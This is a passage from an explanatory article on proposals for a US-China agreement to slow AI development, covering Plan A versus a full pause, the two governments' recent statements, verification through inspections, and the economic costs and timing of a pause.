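An agreement would also give governments great power over who may develop AI. In Plan A, the United States and China would set the limits, and other countries would have little say. Each government would regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator. Open research would make it harder to build a hidden bias into a model. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that accepting serious drawbacks to deal with a big problem is not the same as authoritarianism. But inspections between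 countries would do little to protect people from their own government, which could have TED-AI for years before 2040.

Some critics think Plan A is too permissive. The stricter alternative, which the group calls Plan S, would stop all work on more capable AI for at least several years. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Plan S might be better. The choice depends largely on how long an agreement would last. If it is likely to collapse within a decade, the group would rather use that time to build AI that can help with alignment. If it would last much longer, there is less reason to take the risk of building such AI.

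In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic wanted to restrict research sharing as well, because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo was open to such restrictions but replied that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. Presidents Trump and Xi rejected calls from the technology industry to do so when Xi visited Washington in September, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

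The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for all AI. *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to his use of the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what the two sides would tell each other.

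Presidents Trump and Xi disagreed more openly in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Xi's remarks don't commit China to anything, and a country that is behind has other reasons to want its rival to slow down. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence that China wanted a slowdown, but China is not known to have made one.

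### If AGI comes early, or decades from now

The AI Futures Project's November dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a pause would not contradict them, but it would prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. Critics and supporters could disagree about whether the pause had worked or AGI had never been close. Governments would have to judge the forecast by what happened before the pause, such as how much research AI was already doing.

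The group's new dates also make its own plan harder to carry out. In *AI 2040*, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, but the group now expects SAR in 2027. Even if work on the monitoring equipment started immediately, it would not be ready until about the end of 2027 at the earliest. An earlier date makes a slowdown more urgent but leaves less time to arrange one that countries can verify, so the group wants companies to pause first.

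If AGI is decades away, the cost of an agreement depends on what it prohibits. A rule against very rapid, automated progress would cost little because it would rarely constrain companies. Stopping all training would cost much more. If better models would have added half a percentage point to economic growth each year, a ten-year halt that prevented all of that growth would leave output about 5% lower in the tenth year. The losses over the decade would total about 27% of a year's output, or roughly $8 trillion for the United States.

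The loss from a pause would be smaller if Narayanan is right that companies have barely begun to use the models they already have. Kokotajlo agrees that today's AI would change the world about as much as the internet did, even if it never improved. People who expect slow adoption therefore have less reason to fear a short pause, although they also see less need for one.

An agreement could also come too soon. A 15-year agreement signed in 2027 would end in 2042, eight years before the expert panel's median date for AGI. Countries would have accepted the drawbacks of the delay and might have no agreement when they needed one.

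For anyone unsure when AGI will arrive, preparing for a slowdown makes more sense than starting one immediately. Clark reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, a research organisation, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The expert panel's dates imply about a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. At that probability, spending a hypothetical $5 billion to develop the monitoring equipment would be worthwhile if having it ready in that case would prevent more than $100 billion of harm.
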